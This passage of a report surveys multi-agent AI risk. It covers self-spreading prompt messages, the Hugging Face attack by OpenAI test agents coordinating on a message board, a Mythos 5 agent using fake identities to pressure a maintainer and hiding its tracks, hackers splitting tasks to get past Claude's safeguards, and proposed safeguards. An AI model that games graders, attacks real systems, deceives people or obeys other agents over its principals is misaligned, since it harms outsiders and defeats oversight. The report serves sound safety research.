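Harmful messages generally spread less well than benign ones, and agents with other work to do often forgot to pass a message on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

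### How far a warning helps

The most effective defence was also the easiest to implement. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to agents' instructions, telling them not to comply with requests to do something and pass it on. This stopped the action messages almost completely. The researchers then tried more than 150 new messages designed to defeat the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond one agent. Some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to remove the message. Anderson reads the study as evidence that this kind of spread is currently easy to mitigate.

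That seems right for messages that openly ask agents to spread them, but it is less informative about Vaid's cheats, which contained no such request. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) describes another kind of spread without a request. Agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents, and repeating the agents' original instructions often made this worse.

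*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that agents can also spread bad goals through memory, by writing them into notes that later agents inherit. This happened in 18% of runs even when the first agent had misaligned values but no instruction to spread them. In tests of defences, an AI auditor cut the rate of spread from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory cut it to 11%, and the goals still spread in some runs because agents left them in ordinary files instead.

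Combining several defences can work better than using one. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four changes to a six-agent system cut the success rate of prompt injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. At the lower rate, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would still expect about four to succeed.

### Microsoft's always-on agents

Microsoft tested planted messages in a more realistic setting, the internal platform where its researchers also staged the smear campaign. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had built up weeks of conversations there. A timer activated them every few minutes, so they could act without a request from their users.

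The researchers sent one agent a message disguised as a game. It reached all six agents in the test group, and each revealed private data and forwarded the message. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had caused more than 100 language model calls, at the expense of the agents' users.

Each agent forwarded the message to just one other, so the reproduction number was about 1. The message kept moving, but the number of agents receiving it did not grow with each step. Six agents are too few to show how far it would have spread across the whole platform.

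The smear campaign spread more like Vaid's cheats, in that agents joined in after seeing others do so. The false accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented supporting evidence. One agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. In a third test, three fake accounts vouched for one another, and many agents that tried to verify a request accepted this as confirmation.

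Good habits spread as well. After the attacks started a discussion, one agent wrote a post about privacy that became one of the most popular on the platform. Other agents later used the post's language to refuse attacks that had previously worked. Microsoft did not run a comparison without the post, so it is unclear how much of the resistance it caused.

### Whether a large cascade has happened in deployment

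Researchers have not yet documented a large cascade from agent to agent in ordinary deployment. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for one in 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing one spam campaign and filtering the rest, they found about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that tried to start self-spreading messages. A few accounts wrote most of the posts in each cluster. In the clearest case, seven accounts posted on the same schedule, and when they stopped, the activity soon died down. Some agents obeyed the message but showed no sign of passing it to others.

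The search relied largely on keywords that would flag explicit attempts, so it could have missed habits that agents copied quietly. It also covered only one public site, and a cascade among a company's private agents might leave no public record.

The closest known case is the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack began in OpenAI's own tests, with some monitoring switched off, but it damaged a real company's security. At least one agent justified continuing the attack by saying its peers were doing it, which suggests copying. But Anderson points out that agents probably found the shared message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Many of them may have misbehaved because they were similar models stuck on similar tasks, and the public evidence does not show how many would have joined if others had not.

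## Agent interactions observed outside experiments

Outside experiments, owners decide how many agents interact, no experimenter limits what the agents can affect, and their mistakes reach people who never agreed to take part. Agents still rarely act for both buyer and seller in real purchases, so most of the evidence comes from a social network, a shared workspace and three security incidents. Two of the incidents began as tests, but the agents went on to attack real companies and people.

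### Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, modelled on Reddit, that became famous in early 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called "submolts", while people are only supposed to watch. Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

Some of the best-known posts showed agents discussing consciousness, founding religions and expressing hostility towards people. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a study by Li that attributes these trends to human direction. This is hard to check because, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), verification of whether an agent or a person ran an account was weak or absent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from behaviour that arose among the agents, cites a security finding that the site had exposed 1.5 million API keys, the codes that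 software uses to log in. Someone with an agent's key could have posted in its name.

Work summarised in *When Agents Talk* found that rapid early growth later gave way to spam and falling engagement. The paper's own analysis found 74 classes of malicious activity and two dedicated spam campaigns. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues judged 27% of about 44,000 posts harmful, with more of them in discussions of governance. This figure describes the posts' content and does not show that they harmed anyone.

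The agents also interacted less than the volume of posts suggested. In a study by Williams and Ferdinand, which the same paper summarises, nearly all active agents were connected within a day, but most were broadcasting, and they returned one another's attention far less often than people do on Reddit or Bluesky. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026).

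Moltbook is therefore weak evidence both for and against multi-agent risk. The ideas in the alarming posts may have come from people. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no large cascade, but that may be partly because the agents read and answered one another so little.

### More than a year in the AI Village

The AI Village is smaller and much easier to follow. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI agents can do, gave several models their own computers, a group chat, email and shared documents, then set them a common goal. The Village began with four agents running two hours a day and grew over more than a year to 27 agents running eight hours a day. The agents come from several companies. Each goal lasts one to three weeks, and goals have included running merchandise shops, raising money for charity and reducing global poverty.

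*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is an account by Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the daily runs. Many of the problems began with memory. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. In this process, the agent tends to keep its conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them.

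In one case, the agents imagined a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it had never existed, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting. Their logs showed a long search, but that was not evidence that the document existed. An agent later wrote in the Village's history that the group had chosen to trust its own experience over official statements.

In another case, a group of agents abandoned a correct belief. During a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the public chat that it was one, then denied having said so. It kept denying it after another agent produced the timestamped logs. Other agents began to doubt the evidence, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

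The agents' errors also reached outsiders. As part of the poverty project, they built a tool to check which benefits people qualified for and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded it as a sign of interest and exaggerated it in later messages, until they were telling prospective users that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

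A single agent with a poor memory could have made the Heifer mistake by misreading its own notes. The saboteur's denial is better evidence of a group failure, because an agent that had been right gave in to others that were wrong. Kozobarich doesn't say how often either kind of failure occurred, and memorable failures are more likely to be reported than uneventful days. The Village is useful because observers can watch mistakes develop over weeks, which few experiments allow.

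### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and found that hackers were using Claude to spy on other organisations. The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* reports that investigators believed the hackers had links to China. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November and called the group GTG-1002. According to The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again*, the hackers made roughly 30 attacks on companies and governments, and AI carried out 80–90% of the work. Anthropic said a small number succeeded.

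The hackers used Claude to divide the campaign into smaller jobs that each looked harmless, and gave these to other Claude agents. Anderson considers this a clear example of safety failing to compose, since each agent could behave acceptably by its own standards while the group carried out an attack. The method resembles the experiment in which Jones and colleagues split a harmful coding task between two models.

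But a single group of hackers controlled all the agents. The hackers chose the targets, set up the team and deceived the model about what it was doing, so the agents did not develop this plan among themselves. The hackers might have achieved much the same, more slowly, by giving the jobs to one agent in a series of separate conversations. Dividing the task helped them more than any influence the agents had on each other.

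The public account of the campaign comes from Anthropic, which had the records of what Claude did. Anthropic had some interest in showing that it could catch such attackers, but admitting that spies had used its product was unflattering.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was different because nobody had requested it. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code, or "flag". OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately, and switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. The main events below are drawn from the accounts of OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators.

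- **May:** During training, an agent leaves a note in a shared internal system, asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes and start to use the system as a message board. One OpenAI team notices some of this activity late in the month.
- **4–7 July:** Heavy traffic from agents crashes the system. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages, and resumes testing.
- **8 July:** An agent with an impossible task starts a new board. More than 50 agents join within a few hours.
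- **10–11 July:** An agent finds login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and later a way to obtain data from the company's servers. Hundreds of agents join the attack.
- **12–13 July:** Many agents stop running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face locks out the rest.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible.
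- **19–21 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face and then the public.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

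Outsiders know far more about this attack than about the espionage campaign. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents. They worked on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI did not pay for the assessment, but it agreed the questions with them, set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report.

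The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model had powered the rest. Sol sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

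### What the message board added

Some of the agents' bad behaviour clearly did not depend on interaction with other agents. OpenAI's records from earlier in the year show that agents had already attempted several of the same things when working alone.

| Stage | What agents did alone or together |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around the limits of the test environment | One agent tried this on 8 May, before the first message board existed. |
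| Using exposed Hugging Face credentials | One agent did so on 13 May, apparently without help, while looking for a missing file. |
| Finding a first way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers | One agent found it in July, using credentials it had looked for after a request on the board. |
| Spreading through Hugging Face's systems | Hundreds of agents took part, many with specialised roles and some acting as coordinators. |

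Agents usually seem to have started looking for help when they were given impossible tasks. Agents that could finish their work honestly had little reason to do so. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Once the board existed, however, agents could do things that no lone agent could. The investigators' best example is an experiment that might ruin an agent's own task. A lone agent gains nothing from such a test because it has no further chance to use the result. On the board, some agents volunteered for these experiments so that others could benefit. One coordinator had recruiters look for agents that were nearly out of time and persuade them to take the risk. People wanted agents in the simulated fisheries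 to make this kind of sacrifice for the group.

That coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with it. But agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

The board also spread one harmful mistake. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead they attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. An agent working alone could have made the same wrong guess, but here early members passed it on to newcomers as fact, and hundreds of agents based their work on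 it.

It is harder to tell how much the agents made one another more willing to cause harm. In one case, an agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that the attack could work.

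The 90% figure doesn't show that a typical agent would have joined, because the board's roughly 1,200 users were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched and were probably already looking for a way to cheat.

Some agents refused. One read about the attack on the board, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to help. OpenAI also reports that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Anderson wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group, but his article appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. Agents sometimes restrained one another. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and asked the others to consent or veto, another told it not to send the email.

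Agents could probably have attempted to attack Hugging Face without the board, but the board probably accounts for much of the attack's speed and scale. OpenAI's missing safeguards were at least as important. In later tests, agents running with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. With tens of thousands of agents, that reduction still might not prevent every case, and a single agent was enough to start the board. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

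### Mythos 5 in the British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident a few weeks later. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem.

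AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said several cases came close.

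The coordination was simpler than at OpenAI. An agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind. Agents in later runs found and used these. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent deliberately published its own account details for this purpose.

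AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent, which invented the people who seemed to support the malicious code. Anderson's summary of the incident gives coordination a larger role, describing agents that coordinated while they pressured a maintainer. iTnews reports that the shared account was part of a separate run. Cooperation might have made a later attempt easier, but one agent was mostly responsible for the worst thing that happened in these tests.

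AISI blames several features of its own test. The task was hard, mistakes in the instructions sometimes made it look impossible to solve within the rules, and the instructions didn't forbid deceiving people or using the internet for other purposes. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. After reading the full prompt, Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models had found loopholes and hadn't broken any rules.

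Schneier's explanation works well for the shared accounts, which nobody had prohibited, but less well for the attempted attack. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests that it expected people to object. The agent had also thought the site was probably real, yet it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI describes the evidence on what the agents believed as mixed.

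### Are these really group failures?

Anderson writes that in all three incidents, agents together did something that tests of individual agents would not have predicted. He points out that Hammond and colleagues had warned of such groups in 2025. He says his evidence is unclear on how strongly the OpenAI agents influenced one another.

The simpler explanation is that persistent models, given very hard tasks and few safeguards, will break rules whether or not other agents are present. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes even that incident as the work of a single agent that pursued its objective too far. On this explanation, groups look important mainly because companies run so many copies at once.

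Anthropic (2026) has since published good evidence for this view. In September 2026, it assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In each case, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. One of these agents, built on Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real security company's database. Anthropic found no attempt to contact other agents. It attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models favoured evidence that their surroundings were simulated.

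When Anthropic recreated one of these situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. No other agents were there to encourage them, so an agent can plan and carry out a real break-in without a group's influence.

The simple explanation doesn't account for what happened next at Hugging Face, where agents with different tasks gave up their own chances of success to help others, and one that had stopped for ethical reasons resumed on another's order. OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training some agents to delegate work and communicate. It believes its models carried the habit into settings where they were supposed to be alone. During one training run, the rate of serious unauthorised communication rose. Anderson suspects that similar training at Anthropic may have contributed to the British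 incident, although Anthropic has not confirmed this.

If that is right, the two explanations overlap. A tendency to follow orders from strangers is a property of each model, and developers can train it out of each one. But it causes no trouble until another agent gives an order, so a test with only one agent would miss it.

### Why the incidents give no rate

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often groups of agents fail. AISI's figure of 9 runs in 43 can't be treated as a general rate, because the runs were not independent: agents in some runs used what agents in others had left behind. All the runs also took place in one test, with safeguards off. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

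Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found only the four incidents of that severity. Dividing four by 481 million doesn't give a useful rate either, because many of the agents in those records had no internet connection and no reason to attack anything, so they had no opportunity to fail in the same way. A better denominator would be the number of agents that had both an internet connection and a reason to attack something. For groups, it would be the number that could also contact one another. No company has published such figures for agents in ordinary use.

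The Hugging Face attack has no comparison group. The obvious experiment would give the same tasks to the same models, half with a message board and half without. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the research model, and says even its own researchers cannot use it. Others could try the experiment with different models, but the result might not apply to this one.

The incidents people discover are also unusual. On 27 June, an alert about network scanning inside OpenAI's research systems led its responders to the first message board, although they did not stop the test. AISI noticed strange network traffic. Two pricing agents that settle on a high price would cause neither a scanning alert nor strange traffic. All three incidents involve hacking, perhaps because hacking sets off alarms and because developers remove safeguards to test for it. They give almost no information about collusion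 or quiet mistakes in ordinary work.

Most of the accounts come from organisations with something at stake. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to advertise the new models' power. Hugging Face, the victim, says it reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI had identified itself as the source, which is hard to reconcile with this suspicion. A more realistic worry is that companies choose what outsiders may examine. Wijk and colleagues could not study the events in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also acknowledge that, while editing their report, they considered whether harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

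A company's first account of an incident can be wrong even when the company is trying to be open. In July, Anthropic described three of its four incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own explanations. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, and AISI has said it also wants METR to review AISI's own incident.

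Another limit of these incidents is that a single organisation or group of hackers ran all the agents that worked together in each one, so none of them shows what happens when agents with different principals bargain or compete. The closest case was Hugging Face's defence, in which the company used AI to detect the attack and then reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to help with the reconstruction because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open model that anyone can download, on its own machines.

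## Research programmes, laboratory tests and proposed safeguards

In 2026 several funders began to pay for research on agents with different principals. Known incidents provide little evidence about such agents. Engineers and lawyers have proposed safeguards, but nobody has yet tried most of them on a large scale.

### The $10 million call

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation announced up to $10 million in funding for research on how large groups of agents behave, with support from Google's charity, Google.org. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body that funds ambitious research. Applicants could request up to $300,000 for exploratory work or up to $1 million for a larger project.

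Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priority areas:

- **Testbeds:** realistic simulations, such as marketplaces and jobs that involve several organisations.
- **Agent networks:** how groups gain new abilities, and how they fail or become volatile.
- **Infrastructure:** stress tests of the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment.
- **Oversight:** ways to monitor deployed groups and limit the harm they do.

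The funders say three documents inspired them: *Distributional AGI Safety*, the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, and ARIA's plan for its own Scaling Trust programme.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, explained the purpose of the $10 million to MIT Technology Review: "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet". He hopes the money will start work in universities, which can look further ahead than companies do. Heaven (2026), in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*, notes that the sum is small beside the budgets of Google DeepMind's own research teams.

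Shah's remark is too strong as a description of research on interacting agents in general, which began in the 1970s, but it is more accurate about safety research. Researchers still lack standard tests for comparing one model's behaviour in groups with another's, and testbeds come first on the funders' list.

Under the call, for-profit companies can join a project but not lead one, and grantees cannot use the money to lobby or to argue for particular legislation. The funders planned to name the recipients in autumn 2026, but the Cooperative AI Foundation had posted no announcement by late October, and none appears to have followed by early December.

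### ARIA's Scaling Trust

Scaling Trust has a budget of nearly £50 million, several times that of the joint call, but safety is only part of its purpose. ARIA wants agents to make agreements with each other quickly, cheaply and without going through a company. In the February 2026 version of its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust*, ARIA suggests that a delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents a small pollution fee to enter their street. Negotiating such a deal today would cost far more than the fee.

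ARIA divides an agent's work into four parts. Applied to the traveller and the hotel in Lisbon, they might go as follows.

1. The travel agent turns the traveller's wishes into exact rules, such as "do not reveal my maximum price".
2. It negotiates with the booking agent until both accept a shared set of rules.
3. The agents choose or write a security protocol that enforces those rules. One kind can tell both sides whether the traveller's maximum is at least the hotel's minimum without revealing either figure.
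4. The travel agent gives the traveller a report with proof of what happened.

This could save deals that fail because each side hides its price, though either agent could still enter a false figure in the hope of better terms.

ARIA is funding tools, theory and a testing ground called the Arena. Teams working on tools and theory can receive £100,000 to £3 million for 3 to 18 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the first recipients, including a University of Cambridge group that embeds watermarks in robots' movements and another team studying models that produce a checkable proof with each answer.

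The Arena is due to open in early 2027. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page describes a physical site in Britain where agents will run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA will score the agents on how well they complete tasks and obey their security rules, and will reward rival teams for making them break those rules. Andon Labs, which created Vending-Bench Arena, is helping to build the site. Because the agents will have different owners and real goods to sell, the results should be more informative about multi-principal systems than those of most existing simulations.

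### The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants and memo

The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded this area since 2021, usually with smaller sums. The 17 grants it had published by July 2025 total about $3.7 million after currency conversion. The two largest, $500,000 each, went to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that studies the game theory of AI agents and a Stanford project on how people judge whether an agent helped or hindered another. It also gave about $294,000 to a University of Washington project on cooperative norms, which includes work on testbeds such as GovSim.

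The Cooperative AI Foundation's later grants covered more political subjects. It paid the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to examine how interacting agents might affect international security. It also funded Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University to measure AI systems' ability to coerce, which depends partly on the same skills as cooperation.

In September 2026 the foundation published a memo on governance, based on a workshop it held in Paris with the Brookings Institution. Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) summarises the memo's five recommendations: identify agents, evaluate them in groups, monitor them continuously, report incidents, and give companies incentives to behave responsibly. The last two go beyond the research areas in the joint call. Incident reporting might have helped in 2026, since an OpenAI team noticed some of its agents' message-board activity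 in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But staff would first have had to recognise that the activity was important.

### What laboratories test before release

Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. In August 2026, Anderson found very few multi-agent tests in these cards. The only ones were Vending-Bench Arena, where several Claude models had formed cartels, and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5's abilities in a group.

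That count slightly understates what laboratories had done. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 already had a section on multi-agent search, but Anthropic listed it among capability tests, alongside coding and computer use. A model that does well on such a test could still collude with other agents in a market.

Anderson's count may also be out of date, because Anthropic has published at least three more cards since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed a third in November. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

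Some single-agent tests still help predict what groups will do. For example, Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 obeys prompt injections, and an agent that ignores planted instructions is less likely to pass them on. Anderson accepts that such tests might bring out the same bad behaviour in one agent, but points out that they cannot show how a group would develop or what it could achieve.

Laboratories also study groups of agents outside their release tests, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 experiments on collusion and sabotage. Turning that research into a test that a model must pass would be harder, because training that fixes one failure may cause another. Anderson argues that agents trained to take orders from other agents may join a group too readily. Agents rewarded for their individual share of a team's work may exaggerate their work or hide it from the other agents, and agents trained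 to compete may learn to exploit others. A laboratory that tested only for collusion could choose a model that starts conflicts with other agents.

### Proposed safeguards

The main proposals address different failures and would need different organisations to run them.

| Safeguard | Failure it mainly addresses | Who would have to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Harm that nobody can trace to an owner | Registries, and services that demand identification |
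| Reputation | Cheating by agents that expect no further dealings | Marketplaces or rating services |
| Binding commitments | Conflict, and deals lost through mistrust | Payment systems or blockchains |
| Population-level measurement | Cascades, correlated failures and collusion | AI companies, marketplaces and regulators |
| Liability rules | Harm to people outside the deal | Legislatures, courts and insurers |

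### Identity

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design for agent identity that resembles a car's number plate. The design came out of an August workshop with 25 people from universities, AI laboratories, standards bodies and industry.

1. The owner registers the agent with an independent registry, which records who is legally responsible for it.
2. The registry issues an identifier that does not reveal the owner's name.
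3. A shop or bank that meets the agent decides how much to check. It can ignore the identifier, confirm that it is genuine, or ask for details such as the underlying model and what the owner has authorised.
4. If the agent causes harm, the victim can use legal process to obtain the owner's name.

Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start with existing standards, without a new law. They report no tests of the design, but the 2026 incidents suggest where it might work. During the British tests, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, which would have been harder on a site that required every account to have a registered identifier. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's login details, so a voluntary scheme would not have stopped them.

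An identifier is therefore most useful where services turn away agents that lack one. These services must also distinguish agents from people, which may require human visitors to prove they are human. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* uses shipping as a model for shared rules and registration. But agents are much easier to duplicate than ships. An owner can copy an agent in seconds, split it into different versions or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that can follow these changes, whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

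### Reputation

A reputation system records how an agent has behaved and shows the record to those who might deal with it. Suppose a seller earns €5 on an honest sale and €30 if it sends faulty goods. If it cheats once and buyers then avoid it, costing it 20 future honest sales, it loses €100 to gain an extra €25.

This calculation changes if an agent that cheats can return the next day under a new name, because it can then earn €30 a sale indefinitely. A marketplace could require a €50 deposit for each new identity and keep it if the agent cheats, which would turn the €30 gain into a €20 loss. The deposit would also keep out some honest newcomers with little money.

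Privacy protections make it harder for agents to build a reputation. Hadfield and colleagues' identifiers are "pairwise", which in existing login standards means that each shop sees a different code for the same customer. Two shops could therefore combine their records of an agent only with the registry's help, and a registry that helped would learn a great deal about everyone's purchases.

The experimental evidence is discouraging. Attackers manipulated votes and vouching on Microsoft's internal platform, and repeated dealings did not stop fraud in simulated markets. Several groups of Claude agents became generous in the donor game, which gives some hope. But the program in that game recorded every gift accurately, whereas a real marketplace would have to rely partly on agents' reports about one another.

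### Binding commitments

Agents may escape a social dilemma if they can make binding commitments in advance. In the €100 negotiation described earlier, both assistants bought extra speed, and each user got €40 instead of €50. Each assistant could first deposit €15 in a program that would pay it to the other user if the assistant bought extra speed.

| | Other assistant stays slow | Other assistant buys speed |
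|---|---|---|
| Stay slow | €50 | €45 |
| Buy speed | €45 | €40 |

Staying slow is now better whatever the other assistant does, so both users keep €50.

There is early evidence that agents can write such agreements. ARIA funded a short project by Samuele Marro and colleagues in which pairs of agents that did not trust each other negotiated contracts, then turned them into smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out the terms automatically. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro says nobody can undermine this kind of enforcement and hopes to extend the work to groups of 1,000 agents.

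That confidence applies only to what the program can detect. A blockchain records payments made on it but has no record of an assistant secretly renting more computing power unless somebody reports it. The program would also enforce a mistake in the contract as reliably as the terms the agents intended.

Commitments could make collusion worse. In the market with four sellers, undercutting a price of 20 raised a seller's profit for one round from 250 to 999. A contract that took 750 from any seller who undercut would remove the gain, so the cartel would hold even if sellers didn't care about later rounds. Prices are usually public, so a program could enforce this agreement more easily than the promise not to buy speed. A cartel contract on an open blockchain would give a regulator strong evidence, but sellers might use cryptography to hide it.

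ARIA acknowledges that agents with cryptographic skills could form cartels against people. Its thesis also lists hiding messages from overseers among the technical advantages that agents have over humans. Hadfield and colleagues are more cautious about blockchains, because a rogue agent could use cryptocurrency to build up wealth outside the banking system. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person has explicitly approved it. Under such a rule, some of the contracts that ARIA hopes for would take longer to set up.

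### Measuring whole populations

Suppose 1,000 agents each retry a failed payment once a minute. Each agent's log looks normal, but the bank receives 1,000 extra requests a minute and may fail. Detecting the problem requires counting requests across all the agents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that a security scheme that certifies only individual agents will approve systems whose agents can cause harm by interacting.

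A marketplace could track how many agents take the same action at once, or how far prices stay above costs, and pause trading when either measure passes a limit. The five-second halt during the 2010 flash crash is a good precedent. The limits would need careful testing, since thousands of shopping agents rushing to buy on the morning of a sale might look much like a cascade.

The evidence that individual monitoring misses things is stronger than the evidence that group monitoring works. Anderson cites an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that watched agents separately failed to catch an attack divided among the agents. For group monitoring, OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack early, but it ran that check on an attack it already understood. It also had access to all of the agents' records, which no company has when some of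 the agents belong to someone else.

Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies also publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter. These would report how models behave in use, including escape attempts, cheating and attempts to collude. If companies also reported how many agents had the opportunity to misbehave, the cards could be used to calculate rates of misbehaviour, which nobody can do from incidents alone. Hadfield and colleagues say that companies already have most of the information, and they expect that one company's card would put pressure on others to publish theirs.

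### Liability

Liability rules give a company a reason to prevent harm to people who are not its customers. Suppose a €2 check on a transaction would remove a 1% chance of €500 in damage to an outsider. The check is worth making because it prevents an average of €5 in harm, but the company has no financial reason to make it unless it is liable for the damage.

How courts divide damages also matters when several agents are involved. If three companies' agents contributed to the harm and each company pays a third, a company that makes the check saves only about €1.67 on average. None will spend €2 on the check alone, although together they lose €5 without it. A rule that held one company, such as the marketplace, fully responsible would avoid this and would also encourage that company to refuse agents it could not vet.

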